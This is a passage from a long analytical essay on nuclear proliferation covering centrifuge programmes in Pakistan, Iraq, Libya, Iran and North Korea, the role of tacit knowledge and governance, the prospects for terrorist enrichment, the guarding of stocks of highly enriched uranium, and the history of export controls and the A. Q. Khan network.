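Many more states have some of the technology. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach built a dataset of every country that had a plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium between 1939 and 2012. It contains about thirty countries, roughly two-thirds of which have no nuclear weapons today. This is a generous measure of the ability to build a bomb, because it includes laboratories that could never have made enough material for one. But any such list may miss secret plants. American intelligence took about 16 years to discover Libya's centrifuge programme, and for almost two decades it was unsure whether China had one.

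Far fewer states have tried to build a weapon. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise to forgo nuclear weapons. Kemp's list of states that tried to build them after 1970 includes India, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. India, Pakistan and North Korea are armed today, and South Africa built weapons and gave them up. Iran has enriched uranium to 60% but has not built a weapon, and the other five ended their efforts without one.

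Brazil is a borderline case. Kemp counts it among the states that sought centrifuges for military purposes, but elsewhere he assumes that it wanted only the option of a weapon. Governments seldom announce whether they intend to build a weapon, and some may never have decided, so any count of weapons programmes depends partly on judgement.

Eight of the ten states on the list pursued centrifuges at some point. South Korea and Taiwan are not known to have done so. India appears to have started only after its weapons programme was under way. The other seven of the eight pursued centrifuges while seeking a first weapon, but only Pakistan built one with centrifuge-enriched uranium. Syria dropped its centrifuges early because it was making faster progress with a reactor from North Korea.

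Jenkins wrote in 2014 that only nine members of the NPT were known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work, and that all but Iraq and Syria had abandoned it well before acquiring a weapon. North Korea does not fit this description, since it joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Still, nearly every state in the world belongs to the treaty, so even ten suspected cases would be a small share of its members.

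No state has tested a nuclear weapon for the first time since North Korea in 2006. The think tank CNAS (2026) says the United States and other countries have been relatively successful at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, though it also examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential new nuclear states.

### What follows from the gap

Sweden, Italy, Japan and Australia developed centrifuges but did not use them to make weapons, so the cost and difficulty of enrichment cannot explain why they have no nuclear weapons. Kemp told MIT News that most countries with the technology have stopped there and seem satisfied with being able to build weapons if they ever need them. Their restraint may not be permanent, because a government that changes its mind could still use the knowledge.

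Technology may still have held other states back. In the same interview, Kemp named Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries whose own institutions were not capable of running the research. The record of the seven states that wanted a first weapon and looked to centrifuges also casts doubt on the idea that enrichment has become easy for everyone. But some of them faced foreign pressure or military attack, so their failures do not prove that the engineering was too hard.

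About thirty states had some relevant plant, ten sought weapons after 1970, and four built them. These lists cover different periods and overlap only in part, but they suggest that the decision whether to try has mattered more than success or failure afterwards. Technical difficulty and foreign pressure can influence that decision, as well as politics. A government that expects ten years of setbacks, followed by discovery and sanctions, may decide not to start, and it then looks the same as a government that never wanted the bomb.

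The gap between the number of states that could build nuclear weapons and the number that did also doesn't show how well any particular restraint worked. A state without weapons counts the same whether it didn't want them, was stopped by one restraint, or was stopped by several together. If it didn't want them, inspectors and export controls prevented nothing there, however good they were.

But the record counts against the idea that states build nuclear weapons once they can. In its two studies, Union Carbide named at least ten countries as examples of its three classes. Its industrial examples were West Germany, Sweden and Japan, and none has built nuclear weapons. Of the intermediate countries, India and Israel have built them and Brazil has not. Of the non-industrial countries, Pakistan has built them and Cuba, Egypt and Peru have not. Ten countries are a small sample, and four industrial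 powers were already armed when the company made its first estimates. Even so, all three countries on its list that went on to build weapons came from the classes it considered less able to do so.

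## Why did centrifuge programmes stall or run late?

The small British and American teams of the early 1960s each had a centrifuge ready for mass production in about 15 months. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987 but did not run a complete cascade until 2006. Pakistan and Iraq also took longer than the early teams, and Libya never got a plant working, although all four countries had foreign designs to copy. A stolen or purchased design saved them less time than one would expect, and it may have delayed Pakistan by several years. Drawings leave out much of what an engineer needs to know. The machines were also hard to make, local industry could not supply many of the parts, and governments often managed the programmes badly.

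### What the drawings left out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compares it to riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride could not say exactly how they do it, and nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions. Similarly, even an experienced scientist may need to be taught in person, or go through a long period of trial and error, to repeat a laboratory procedure that someone else has described in writing.

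Much of their evidence comes from attempts to copy the first atomic bombs. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had several scientists who had worked on that bomb, but its attempt to copy it also took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a different design.

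Neither case isolates the effect of the missing skill, because both countries also had to produce the plutonium, which took a huge effort in the war-damaged Soviet Union. Dennis describes a closer test in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. In 1952 the United States founded a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Their first two tests failed, and one did not even bring down the tower that held the device. But Livermore was also trying new materials and techniques, which would have made failure more likely for anyone. The three cases make it hard to believe that a full set of documents is enough, though we can't tell from them how many months of delay the missing skill caused.

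Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the centrifuge plans A. Q. Khan stole did not explain why the designers had chosen one material or dimension over another. An engineer who copies such plans cannot tell which details matter. If a local workshop gets one slightly wrong, the error may be harmless, or it may make the centrifuge tear itself apart. The engineer then has many possible causes to rule out.

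Poor quality control can also hold up a plant for years after engineers have a working prototype. Suppose a plant has 1,000 centrifuges and a tenth of them break each year. Its workshops have to supply 100 working machines a year just to keep the plant the same size. If half of the machines they make fail inspection, they have to build 200.

Technical skills spread better through people who have them than through documents. Physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but according to Dennis, laboratories elsewhere often could not build one without someone who had worked there. Zippe brought that kind of experience to the centrifuge when he rebuilt the Soviet machine in Virginia. Later programmes from Australia to Brazil had only his written reports, so their engineers had to develop the skills themselves. Many did, and Kemp's average of 25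 months includes the time they spent learning. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge, which he calls a "show slower", rarely stops a determined programme but makes it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer.

### Planned machines and working machines

Five states that wanted nuclear weapons, or at least the option to build them, worked from foreign centrifuge designs. The table's machine counts for Libya and Iran come from IAEA inspections, and the count for North Korea comes from American scientists who visited the plant.

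| State | Start | Plan | Working machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Mid-1970s | A plant to make HEU for weapons | A usable design after about six years, then a plant that made HEU |
| Iraq | 1987 | A plant to make HEU for weapons | Test machines by January 1991, but no plant |
| Libya | Early 1980s | 10,000 machines, ordered around 2000 | One test cascade of nine, which never enriched uranium |
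| Iran | 1987 | About 50,000 machines at Natanz | 164 in April 2006; about 19,000 installed by 2015 |
| North Korea | Uncertain | Unknown | About 2,000 in 2010, by the operators' account |

**Pakistan** planned to build a simple centrifuge, the kind that most of the successful programmes Kemp studied began with. It switched to designs Khan had brought home from the Netherlands, and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to suit them. Montgomery writes that Urenco had given up on Khan's design before he stole it, and that the drawings were incomplete and partly wrong. Pakistani industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan set up a network of foreign suppliers. By Kemp's count, the design took six years to complete, against an average of about two for simple home-grown machines.

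Poor management made matters worse, because the enrichment programme competed with a separate plutonium programme and hardly anyone supervised Khan. Pakistan still ended up with a working plant, so the more difficult machine only delayed it, by about four years on Kemp's figures. In 1982, according to news reports that Dennis cites with caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough HEU for two weapons. Dennis thinks this hardly sped up the work, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build the bomb. If the reports are right, however, some of Pakistan's weapons material did not come from its own centrifuges.

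**Iraq** began its secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987. Wood and colleagues recount in Physics Today (2008) that it made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped. With their help, Iraq built a modified version of an old Urenco machine and tested it only days before the war of January 1991. Reaching that test took about 42 months, compared with Kemp's average of 25, so Iraq was slow, but not extraordinarily so. The German engineers may have supplied some of the practical skill that Khan's drawings lacked.

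The wider Iraqi weapons project did much worse. According to Hymans in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, it spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it HEU. Much of the effort went into calutrons, the electromagnetic separators that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. After a year of running them, even the United States had only enough uranium-235 for that one weapon. After invading Kuwait, Iraq also tried to make a single bomb quickly from HEU that France and Russia had supplied earlier, but technical problems delayed that too. Mackenzie and Spinardi add that even the countries best at buying equipment, including Iraq, needed time to learn to operate it.

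**Libya** got the least for its money. It bought a complete kit for an industrial centrifuge plant and drawings for a bomb from Khan's network. After Muammar Qaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors collecting the equipment found much of it still in its original crates. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it, and notes that Qaddafi had also bought advanced Western weapons that his armed forces could not operate. Khan later said that the Libyans and the Iranians lacked the necessary infrastructure, trained staff and technical knowledge. He had reasons to play down what he had sold, but the equipment left in crates supports what he said about Libya.

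It is less clear that Libya failed only because it lacked skill. Montgomery cites evidence that Qaddafi may have valued the programme as a bargaining chip as much as a route to a weapon. If Libya mainly wanted something to trade, it had little reason to unpack the crated equipment.

**Iran** bought its first designs and components from Khan in 1987 and tested machines with small amounts of uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. When an opposition group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002, the programme was 15 years old and had not completed a cascade. Diplomacy caused some of the later delay, because Iran suspended enrichment from November 2003 until January 2006. Not counting the suspension, Iran took about 17 years to get 164 machines running together, about 0.3% of the number it planned for Natanz.

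Iran had bought an old design, some of the parts were used or broken, and nobody supplied the skill or quality control that went with them. Iran's engineers recognised that the machine was poor, but according to Montgomery they did not test their first centrifuge of a new design until 2009. By then they had built their plant and parts supply around the old one. Later breakages are harder to interpret, because the Stuxnet computer worm caused some of them. But the first-generation machine did eventually work in large numbers, and it made up most of the roughly 19,000 centrifuges Iran had installed by 2015.

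### Bad managers, weak states or the wrong help?

The political scientist Jacques Hymans puts most of the blame on management. His 2012 book, *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, covers all 17 projects in which a government was clearly committed to building a bomb, whatever material the project used. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by 2013, and those three took about 17 years. If technical difficulty decided the outcome, the later projects should have been faster, because more of the science was public and more of the equipment was for sale.

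Hymans attributes the slowdown to how the states pursuing the bomb were governed. In most developed countries, rules and professional norms discourage politicians from interfering in technical decisions, so scientists and engineers control their own work. Many of the later projects belonged to what he calls neopatrimonial states, where a ruler governs through personal loyalty and officials expect him to interfere. Engineers who please the ruler do better there than those who bring him bad news. Rulers who want the bomb more also interfere more, which slows the work further.

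A ruler without good advisers may also be unable to judge the experts he hires. In Argentina, Juan Perón gave an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, a laboratory on an island in the Andes, then announced to the world that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion, but Richter had misread his own experiment. A government that cannot keep its experts also loses their tacit knowledge, which its files don't contain. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to train in Western laboratories while Josip Broz Tito was seeking a weapon, and thousands of its scientists and engineers, including several key members of his nuclear programme, chose careers abroad.

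Hymans's figures are weaker evidence for his explanation than they look. Some of the later projects ended because of foreign pressure or military attack, which are not technical failures. He rejects lack of money as the cause because the states that failed had, on average, a higher income per person when they started than the states that succeeded. But the Soviet Union and China were poor per person and could still put enormous resources into a weapon. Under his explanation, a government like Mao's should have failed, yet it tested a bomb nine years after starting. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and shielded its experts from politics. He may well be right, but his theory is difficult to disprove if a well-run project in a badly run state counts as support for it.

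Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares Iraq and Libya and finds that their rulers had too little control over their nuclear programmes. A weak state has few competent officials who can check what scientists report, notice that a project is going wrong or move people where they are needed. In her account, Iraq came close to a weapon, and Libya did not, because Iraq had a much stronger state. Hymans thinks that Iraq was nowhere near a breakthrough, and that Saddam Hussein had probably given up on his nuclear scientists by the time he invaded Kuwait. The centrifuge test of January 1991 gives some support to Braut-Hegghammer's view, but it involved only one machine, and the war ended the programme before it was clear whether Iraq could build a working plant.

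Hymans's explanation implies that a programme needs less political interference, while Braut-Hegghammer's implies that it needs more supervision. Pakistan fits her explanation better, because Khan had almost complete freedom and used it to pursue a design that took three times as long as a simple one.

Montgomery argues that foreign help can slow a programme down. Acquiring a technology is easier than putting it into production and fitting it into a larger programme. A government that buys a design may give up a simpler one, find that its industry cannot make the parts, and become dependent on suppliers who may be unreliable or under surveillance. He cites a count of at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between states from 1958 to 2002, which had limited success.

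Countries look for help when they are already struggling, as Montgomery himself acknowledges. Libya would probably have failed without Khan, so its failure does not prove that he slowed it down. Pakistan is much better evidence that outside help can slow a programme, because it had a simpler plan and dropped it. Iraq is evidence of the opposite, since its programme advanced only after the German engineers arrived. Experienced people seem to help more than documents do, at least where a country has enough engineers to learn from them.

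Montgomery also calls the spread of centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation, partly because trade in the parts alerted foreign intelligence services. That is hard to accept, because Pakistan built its arsenal with centrifuges, North Korea has enlarged its own with them, and Iran has used them to get most of the way to weapons-grade uranium.

### The North Korean exception

North Korea is the strongest counterexample to the view that poor dictatorships cannot manage centrifuges. It had dealings with Khan, but according to Montgomery it chose Pakistan's better second design and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. As late as July 2008, outsiders had found traces of HEU on North Korean documents but no sign of an enrichment plant. In November 2010, North Korean officials showed a centrifuge hall to American scientists led by Siegfried Hecker, a former director of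 Los Alamos, and said it held 2,000 working centrifuges.

Rule by one family should have produced the kind of interference in North Korea that Hymans describes. He claims only that such states take longer and fail more often, and North Korea's first weapon did take a long time. But nobody outside the country knows when serious work on its centrifuges began, so nobody can say whether that work was slow. Braut-Hegghammer's explanation fits the case better, because a state can be poor and still be strong enough to direct its engineers and factories. North Korea is also consistent with Montgomery's point about making parts at home. It had already run a reactor and separated plutonium, so it had experienced nuclear engineers before it built its centrifuge plant.

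The successful programmes Kemp describes are a weaker test of the three explanations, because all three predict success in those cases. Most of the programmes had capable industry and chose a simple machine, and their small teams probably gave politicians little reason to interfere. Pakistan was also attempting something harder, so it is risky to attribute the difference between their two years and its six to the kind of state alone.

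The type of centrifuge and the country's industry and expertise together explain which programmes ran into trouble better than bad government alone. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands built advanced centrifuges successfully, with strong industries and the original designers. Brazil had less industry but started from Zippe's reports on the simple Soviet machine, and after eight years it announced that it had enriched uranium. Pakistan, Iran and Libya tried to copy an advanced machine with little industry and without the people who had designed it, and all three ran into serious trouble. Bad government may still explain why these three countries chose such a machine and stuck with it.

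### Delay or prevention?

Of the five states, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea eventually got centrifuge plants working. War ended Iraq's programme. Libya comes closest to having been unable to do the engineering, since it had almost nothing working after about twenty years, but its programme ended because Qaddafi gave it up in a diplomatic deal. Technical failure has mostly delayed centrifuge programmes, by a few years in Pakistan and by well over a decade in Iran. A delay prevents a weapon only if something else stops the programme in the meantime.

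The record of programmes that governments started may also understate the effect. A leader who doubts that his country's engineers can do the work may never start a programme, so the record would leave that country out.

These delays may get shorter. Kemp argues, in a passage that Nextgov quotes, that the technology has not advanced while countries' abilities have grown for half a century. Dennis illustrates such growth with the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only in laboratories with an unusually skilled technician. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Better machine tools could similarly reduce the skill needed for some of the precision work in a centrifuge.

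Montgomery expects less from new tools. He writes that 3D printing still demands much tacit knowledge, that large parts are difficult to print, and that engineers know less about how printed parts will behave than about conventionally made ones. A 2017 study he cites found no evidence that 3D printing had made nuclear, chemical or biological weapons more likely to spread. Better machine tools also don't fix bad management, such as a ruler who promotes flatterers or a ministry that cannot tell whether its centrifuges work. If Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer are even partly right, programmes in badly run states will keep running late even after the machining has become easy, while a well-run state that decides to build centrifuges can expect little delay from the engineering.

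## What stays scarce when enrichment is cheap?

A state with working centrifuges still needs natural uranium, a plant to turn it into gas, another to turn the enriched gas into metal, a weapon to put the metal in and a way to deliver it. Cheaper enrichment has done little to lower the cost of any of these. These requirements can add years to a programme that starts from nothing, but a government can work on most of them while its engineers are still developing centrifuges. Few governments, if any, have had enough HEU and then failed for lack of anything else. Iraq came closest when it rushed to make a bomb from French and Russian fuel, but war stopped it. Terrorist groups, by contrast, lack the HEU itself.

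### Uranium and its chemistry

One significant quantity takes about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, and the world's mines produce tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Uranium is plentiful but harder to get without conditions. The main exporting countries sell it only for peaceful use and want inspectors to check, so a state that intends to build a weapon is better off mining its own. India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa all mined uranium at home. A new mine and its mill take years to build and are easy to see from a satellite. But satellite images don't show what the uranium is for, and a country with reactors, or plans for them, has a good reason to mine it. Nobody can say with much confidence how long this step delays a weapon, because some states had mines before they had any interest in weapons, including South Africa, which was exporting uranium in the 1950s.

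Mills produce uranium as a solid oxide, which a conversion plant turns into the hexafluoride gas that centrifuges need. The chemicals are corrosive and poisonous, so running the plant takes skill, but the process doesn't involve separating isotopes. Countries that enrich uranium for reactors also need conversion, so a conversion plant, like a mine, could serve either a civilian or a weapons program. A plant that handles 6 tonnes a year can be far smaller than a commercial one, which may handle thousands.

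Turning the enriched gas into metal is a smaller job, because less than 30 kg of the original 6 tonnes is left. The IAEA plans its inspections assuming that a state could turn a pure HEU compound into metal weapon parts in one to three weeks. That excludes the time needed to build and test everything the state needs for the work, which could take far longer. Work on metal is also more revealing than work on gas, since enriched uranium metal has few civilian uses. When Iran made a few grams of uranium metal in 2021, the British, French and German governments said Iran had no credible civilian use for it. They knew about the metal because inspectors were in the country, but a secret laboratory might have gone unnoticed.

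### A weapon and a way to deliver it

If getting fissile material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, as Wood and colleagues wrote in Physics Today, a weapon should follow soon after, and in China it did. China finished its diffusion plant in 1963 and tested a bomb in October 1964, so its designers must have done most of their work before the uranium was ready. The United States was confident enough in its uranium bomb to drop the first one on Hiroshima without testing the design. But both governments assigned weapon design to some of their best scientists, and Livermore's early failures show that even such scientists can fail. States publish little about weapon design, and the few known cases are not enough to estimate how long it generally takes.

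Outsiders also have less to look for. Weapon designers need offices and workshops, which many countries have in large numbers. Monitoring stations can detect a nuclear explosion from across the world, but Israel and South Africa built weapons without an acknowledged test. By most accounts, Pakistan had weapons years before it tested one in 1998.

Developing a missile to deliver a bomb gives other states more warning, because foreign radars and satellites can follow the flight tests. The missile also needs a warhead small enough to carry and tough enough to survive the flight. A first bomb can go in an aircraft instead, and most governments capable of building a bomb already have aircraft that could carry it. China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966, two years after its first nuclear test. North Korea first tested a bomb in 2006 and did not fly a missile of intercontinental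 range until 2017. There is therefore good evidence that missile tests are visible, but much less reason to think that the difficulty of delivery keeps states from building a bomb, because both countries built theirs first and improved their missiles afterwards.

### Could a terrorist group enrich uranium?

A group that wants to explode one crude device does not need a missile or an arsenal. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) concludes that the group's greatest obstacle would be getting enough fissile material, and that expertise would be a smaller one. Because states control nearly all such material, the National Academies expect a group could succeed only if a state helped it, lost control of its stocks or collapsed.

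This conclusion assumes that a group cannot make the material for itself. Analysts have usually argued that it would lack a state's knowledge, infrastructure and money. Some groups could afford Kemp's $20 million, so money is the weakest part of the argument. The strongest part is infrastructure, because the small teams that developed centrifuges in 15 months worked in industrial countries, with good workshops nearby and no police looking for them. Even Libya, a state with a complete kit, never enriched any uranium.

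In *A Framework for Assessing Alternate Proliferation Pathways*, Bevins, Laderman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, questioned this assumption. They argue that it comes from the history of states, which wanted arsenals and therefore needed plants that would run reliably for years. A group that wants one device could build a plant to use once, and give up efficiency, easy maintenance and worker safety. Meanwhile, the richest groups have become richer, and 3D printing, cheap computing and open publication have made some of the technology easier to obtain. They tested the idea on the Islamic State (ISIL), which in early 2015 held territory in Iraq and Syria. They scored each enrichment method on ease of detection, cost and difficulty, and judged that ISIL could have afforded any of them.

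Bevins and colleagues make a reasonable case against the old assumption, but they have not shown that a group could do it. Their scores rank the methods by how attractive each would be to ISIL, and they acknowledge that ISIL could have chosen the best method and still failed. They leave out making the metal and building the weapon, and they found no way to measure how much export controls and inspections would raise the risk of discovery. Their estimate of the money a single-use plant would save rests on comparisons with car tyres and expendable rockets. Their estimate of the time saved rests partly on the speed of the Manhattan Project, which was fast because a rich government gave it almost unlimited resources.

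ISIL was also under air attack throughout the period they examined, and by 2019 it had lost all its territory in Iraq and Syria. An enrichment plant has to stay in one place for years. A group that holds enough territory to build one is likely to have enemies who want that territory back, and a group without territory has to hide the plant from the government of the country it is in. A sympathetic government could remove this difficulty, but the group would then have state backing.

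Buying the material does not look easy either. Of the 2,734 incidents with nuclear material that governments reported to the IAEA between 1993 and 2014, only 19 involved HEU or plutonium, mostly in gram quantities, according to Bevins and colleagues. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that the agency had counted 4,626 incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material by the end of 2025, and that 359 of them were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. These figures leave out undetected smuggling, but in the known cases the quantities fall far short of a weapon. Police seized about 3 kg of HEU in St Petersburg and 2.7 kg in Prague in 1994, and even those amounts were a small fraction of what a crude bomb would need.

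### How Aum Shinrikyo failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, tried to buy a nuclear weapon and to find uranium to build one. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a nuclear war between Japan and the United States would bring about Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) gives the fullest account of these efforts, though RAND warns that some of its sources were unreliable and contradicted one another.

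The cult had plenty of money, more than 300 scientists and perhaps 35,000 followers in Russia. In 1992 Asahara led a delegation to Moscow, where he met the vice-president and the speaker of parliament. The head of Russia's Security Council reportedly received between $500,000 and $1 million from Aum. A senior member wrote "Nuclear warhead. How much?" in his notebook, with a price of $15 million, although it is unclear whether he discussed this with a seller. Aum recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists. But the minister for nuclear energy declined to meet its representatives, and nobody sold the cult a weapon or the material for one. RAND suggests that officials may have suspected a foreign intelligence operation, or feared the consequences of giving nuclear technology to a foreign cult.

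In 1993 Aum bought a sheep farm in Australia, partly to mine uranium, and Asahara brought 25 people to live there. They found little uranium, the authorities refused to let key members back into the country, and the cult gave up the mine.

Aum also had problems unrelated to uranium. None of its scientists was clearly a nuclear physicist, and many were second-rate. Asahara had predicted that Armageddon would begin in 1995, which left no time for a nuclear programme. Chemical weapons were easier and the cult had already made progress with them, so in March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* blames fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership for the failures of both programmes.

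Aum's failure is better evidence about how hard it is to buy nuclear material than about whether a group could enrich uranium, because Aum never got as far as enriching any. The group was rich and had contacts at the top of the Russian government, but it obtained no nuclear material, even though many Western analysts thought at the time that Russian stocks were poorly guarded and officials were open to bribes. Al Qaeda also failed. In Sudan in the mid-1990s it fell for swindlers who offered it fake bomb material, and later, while based in Afghanistan, it consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists but made little progress. These are only two groups, and a more patient one might have found a willing seller.

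### Guarding what already exists

At the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU, not counting irradiated fuel, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. About 1,100 tonnes are in weapons or available for them. The other 140 tonnes include fuel for naval and research reactors and American material awaiting dilution, and only about 4 of those tonnes are in countries without nuclear weapons. If all the HEU were weapons-grade, the total would be about 45,000 significant quantities, and the 4 tonnes would be about 140.

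The world's HEU stock would be much larger if the United States and Russia had not agreed to dilute 500 tonnes into reactor fuel, an amount equal to 40% of today's stock. The National Academies describe the programme as very effective. Dilution is easy because mixing uranium takes no separative work. Reversing it means enriching the fuel again, which a state with centrifuges could do but a group without them could not.

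Governments have also emptied small stores of HEU at civilian sites, many at research reactors. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA (2026)) says that since 1996 it and its predecessors have removed more than 7,350 kg of HEU and plutonium from dozens of countries, or confirmed that others had dealt with it. In 2026 the agency removed the last 13.5 kg of enriched uranium from a Venezuelan reactor that had finished its research in 1991. Even at weapons-grade, that would have been less than half a significant quantity. The largest shipment to the United States, nearly 700 kg, came from Britain, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, so the total does not measure how much HEU has left countries without nuclear weapons.

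The American programme also pays to shut down research reactors or convert them to LEU fuel, so that they need no new HEU, according to the US Department of Energy's budget request (DOE 2025). Senator Dianne Feinstein said that budget cuts had delayed the completion of this work by five years, to 2035.

As of 2024, no terrorists were known to have acquired a nuclear weapon or a crude nuclear device. Guarding and removing HEU probably helped, but few groups have sought nuclear weapons. Bevins and colleagues count six. The guarding has also been imperfect. In the late 1970s two fuel rods disappeared from a research reactor in Kinshasa. Italian police recovered one from smugglers about twenty years later, but RAND could not establish what had happened to the other. The rods held only a little LEU, which would have been extremely hard to use in a bomb.

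International inspectors also cover less than 8 of the world's 1,240 tonnes of HEU, by IPFM's figures, so the safety of the rest depends on how well the nuclear-armed states guard it. The joint American and Russian effort to eliminate weapons material has stalled, and Pakistan is still producing HEU for weapons.

Governments have guarded highly enriched uranium (HEU) better than the knowledge of how to make it. They can count and weigh the material, and once they remove it from a reactor, the reactor's owner no longer has it. The United States could not take back the knowledge in Zippe's centrifuge reports once engineers abroad had read them. But securing HEU protects only against people who cannot make their own. To stop a state that is building centrifuges, other governments have to keep it from getting the machines and their parts, or find the plant in time.

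## Did export controls slow the spread?

Export controls have made centrifuges slower and more expensive to build for states that needed foreign parts, but they have done much less to hinder states that could make a simple centrifuge at home. Governments introduced most of the controls only after some country had exploited a gap. Sixteen years passed between Britain's discovery that Pakistan might be buying ordinary industrial goods for centrifuges and the first agreed international list of such goods.

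### Rules that followed failures

Governments first tried secrecy. When the AEC moved to classify American centrifuge research in 1960, its officials knew that classification alone would achieve little. West Germany had the most complete centrifuge programme in the world and its research was open, and Brazil had bought several machines some years earlier. Documents released by the National Security Archive show that the State Department expected the West Germans to resist, because their neighbours might take secrecy as a sign of a weapons programme. AEC staff also wanted safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade, since classification could protect only the latest advances. Urenco's designs were secret by the 1970s, but Khan was still able to steal them.

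Since 1970, Article III.2 of the NPT has barred members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA applies safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) traces multilateral export controls to this clause. A group of exporting countries called the Zangger Committee then listed the equipment the clause covered. The list was short, and it did not bind France, a major exporter that had stayed out of the treaty.

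In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, partly because the two countries had agreed the sale before the IAEA existed. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, traces the response through British government archives. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to talks that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). The seven countries soon agreed on guidelines that required a buyer to protect its purchase from theft, accept inspections of it, promise not to use it for explosives, and get the seller's consent before enriching uranium above 20% in a supplied plant. The sellers promised restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. By the time the IAEA published the guidelines in 1978, the group had fifteen members.

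The guidelines had two large gaps. A buyer could keep its other nuclear plants closed to inspectors, because France refused to make inspection of all of them a condition of sale. The guidelines also left out *dual-use goods*, industrial products with both ordinary and nuclear uses. The full group met in September 1977 and not again until March 1991. France feared that further meetings would anger developing countries, which already suspected the suppliers of acting as a cartel. President Carter's administration was preoccupied with reprocessing and had started a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the American official in charge, later told Stewart that the study had in effect shelved the question of full inspections.

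Pakistan's centrifuge programme relied mainly on dual-use goods. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, electrical devices that many industries use to run motors. Some types can also run centrifuges, but no international rule restricted them. Britain eventually controlled its own exports and separately approached eleven other governments. Five of those countries had inverter manufacturers, and the other six might have had them. One British trade official accepted the ban in October 1978 but doubted that it would work and worried about the harm to ordinary trade. British diplomats were wary of involving the Soviet Union because their main aim was to keep Pakistan from moving closer to Moscow. Only some governments agreed to controls over the following years.

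Supplier countries were better at restricting plutonium technology than centrifuge technology. France cancelled the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, largely because of American pressure. A reprocessing plant is a large, obvious purchase, and very few countries could sell one. Centrifuge parts came from many companies, most of which had never thought of themselves as part of the nuclear trade.

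After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret weapons programme that had bought from Western companies. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, this discovery led the NSG to adopt controls on dual-use goods in 1992. The group also began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities before any new nuclear sale, which became much easier once France joined the NPT that year. Members started telling one another when they refused an export licence, so that the buyer could not just go to another country. A later rule covers unlisted goods if the seller has reason to think they are for a nuclear explosive.

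Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, denied that Iraq had revealed a new problem. He said the war had won support for a measure that officials already had in mind. Stewart thinks the Nuclear Suppliers Group would probably have coordinated controls on Pakistan's purchases much earlier if it had kept meeting. That seems right, though the same governments might still have put trade or the Cold War first. In 2008 the group exempted India from its own requirement for full safeguards, even though India's nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

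### A. Q. Khan's network

Khan took drawings from the Netherlands and also had contacts among the European companies that supplied Urenco. By 1977 he was buying from these suppliers for Pakistan, and he later used the same network to sell nuclear technology abroad for profit.

RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* (2023) describes what Khan's three known customers received. After his first sales to Iran, Khan is thought to have supplied North Korea with about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment around 2000. Much of what he sold was second-hand Pakistani equipment, and some was so poor that he had to replace it. Libya's order was far larger. Its plant needed around a million parts, more than Pakistan could spare, so the network took over a factory in Malaysia to make many of them. The CIA believed that Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but the Libyans told CIA officers they had thought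 the price was $200 million.

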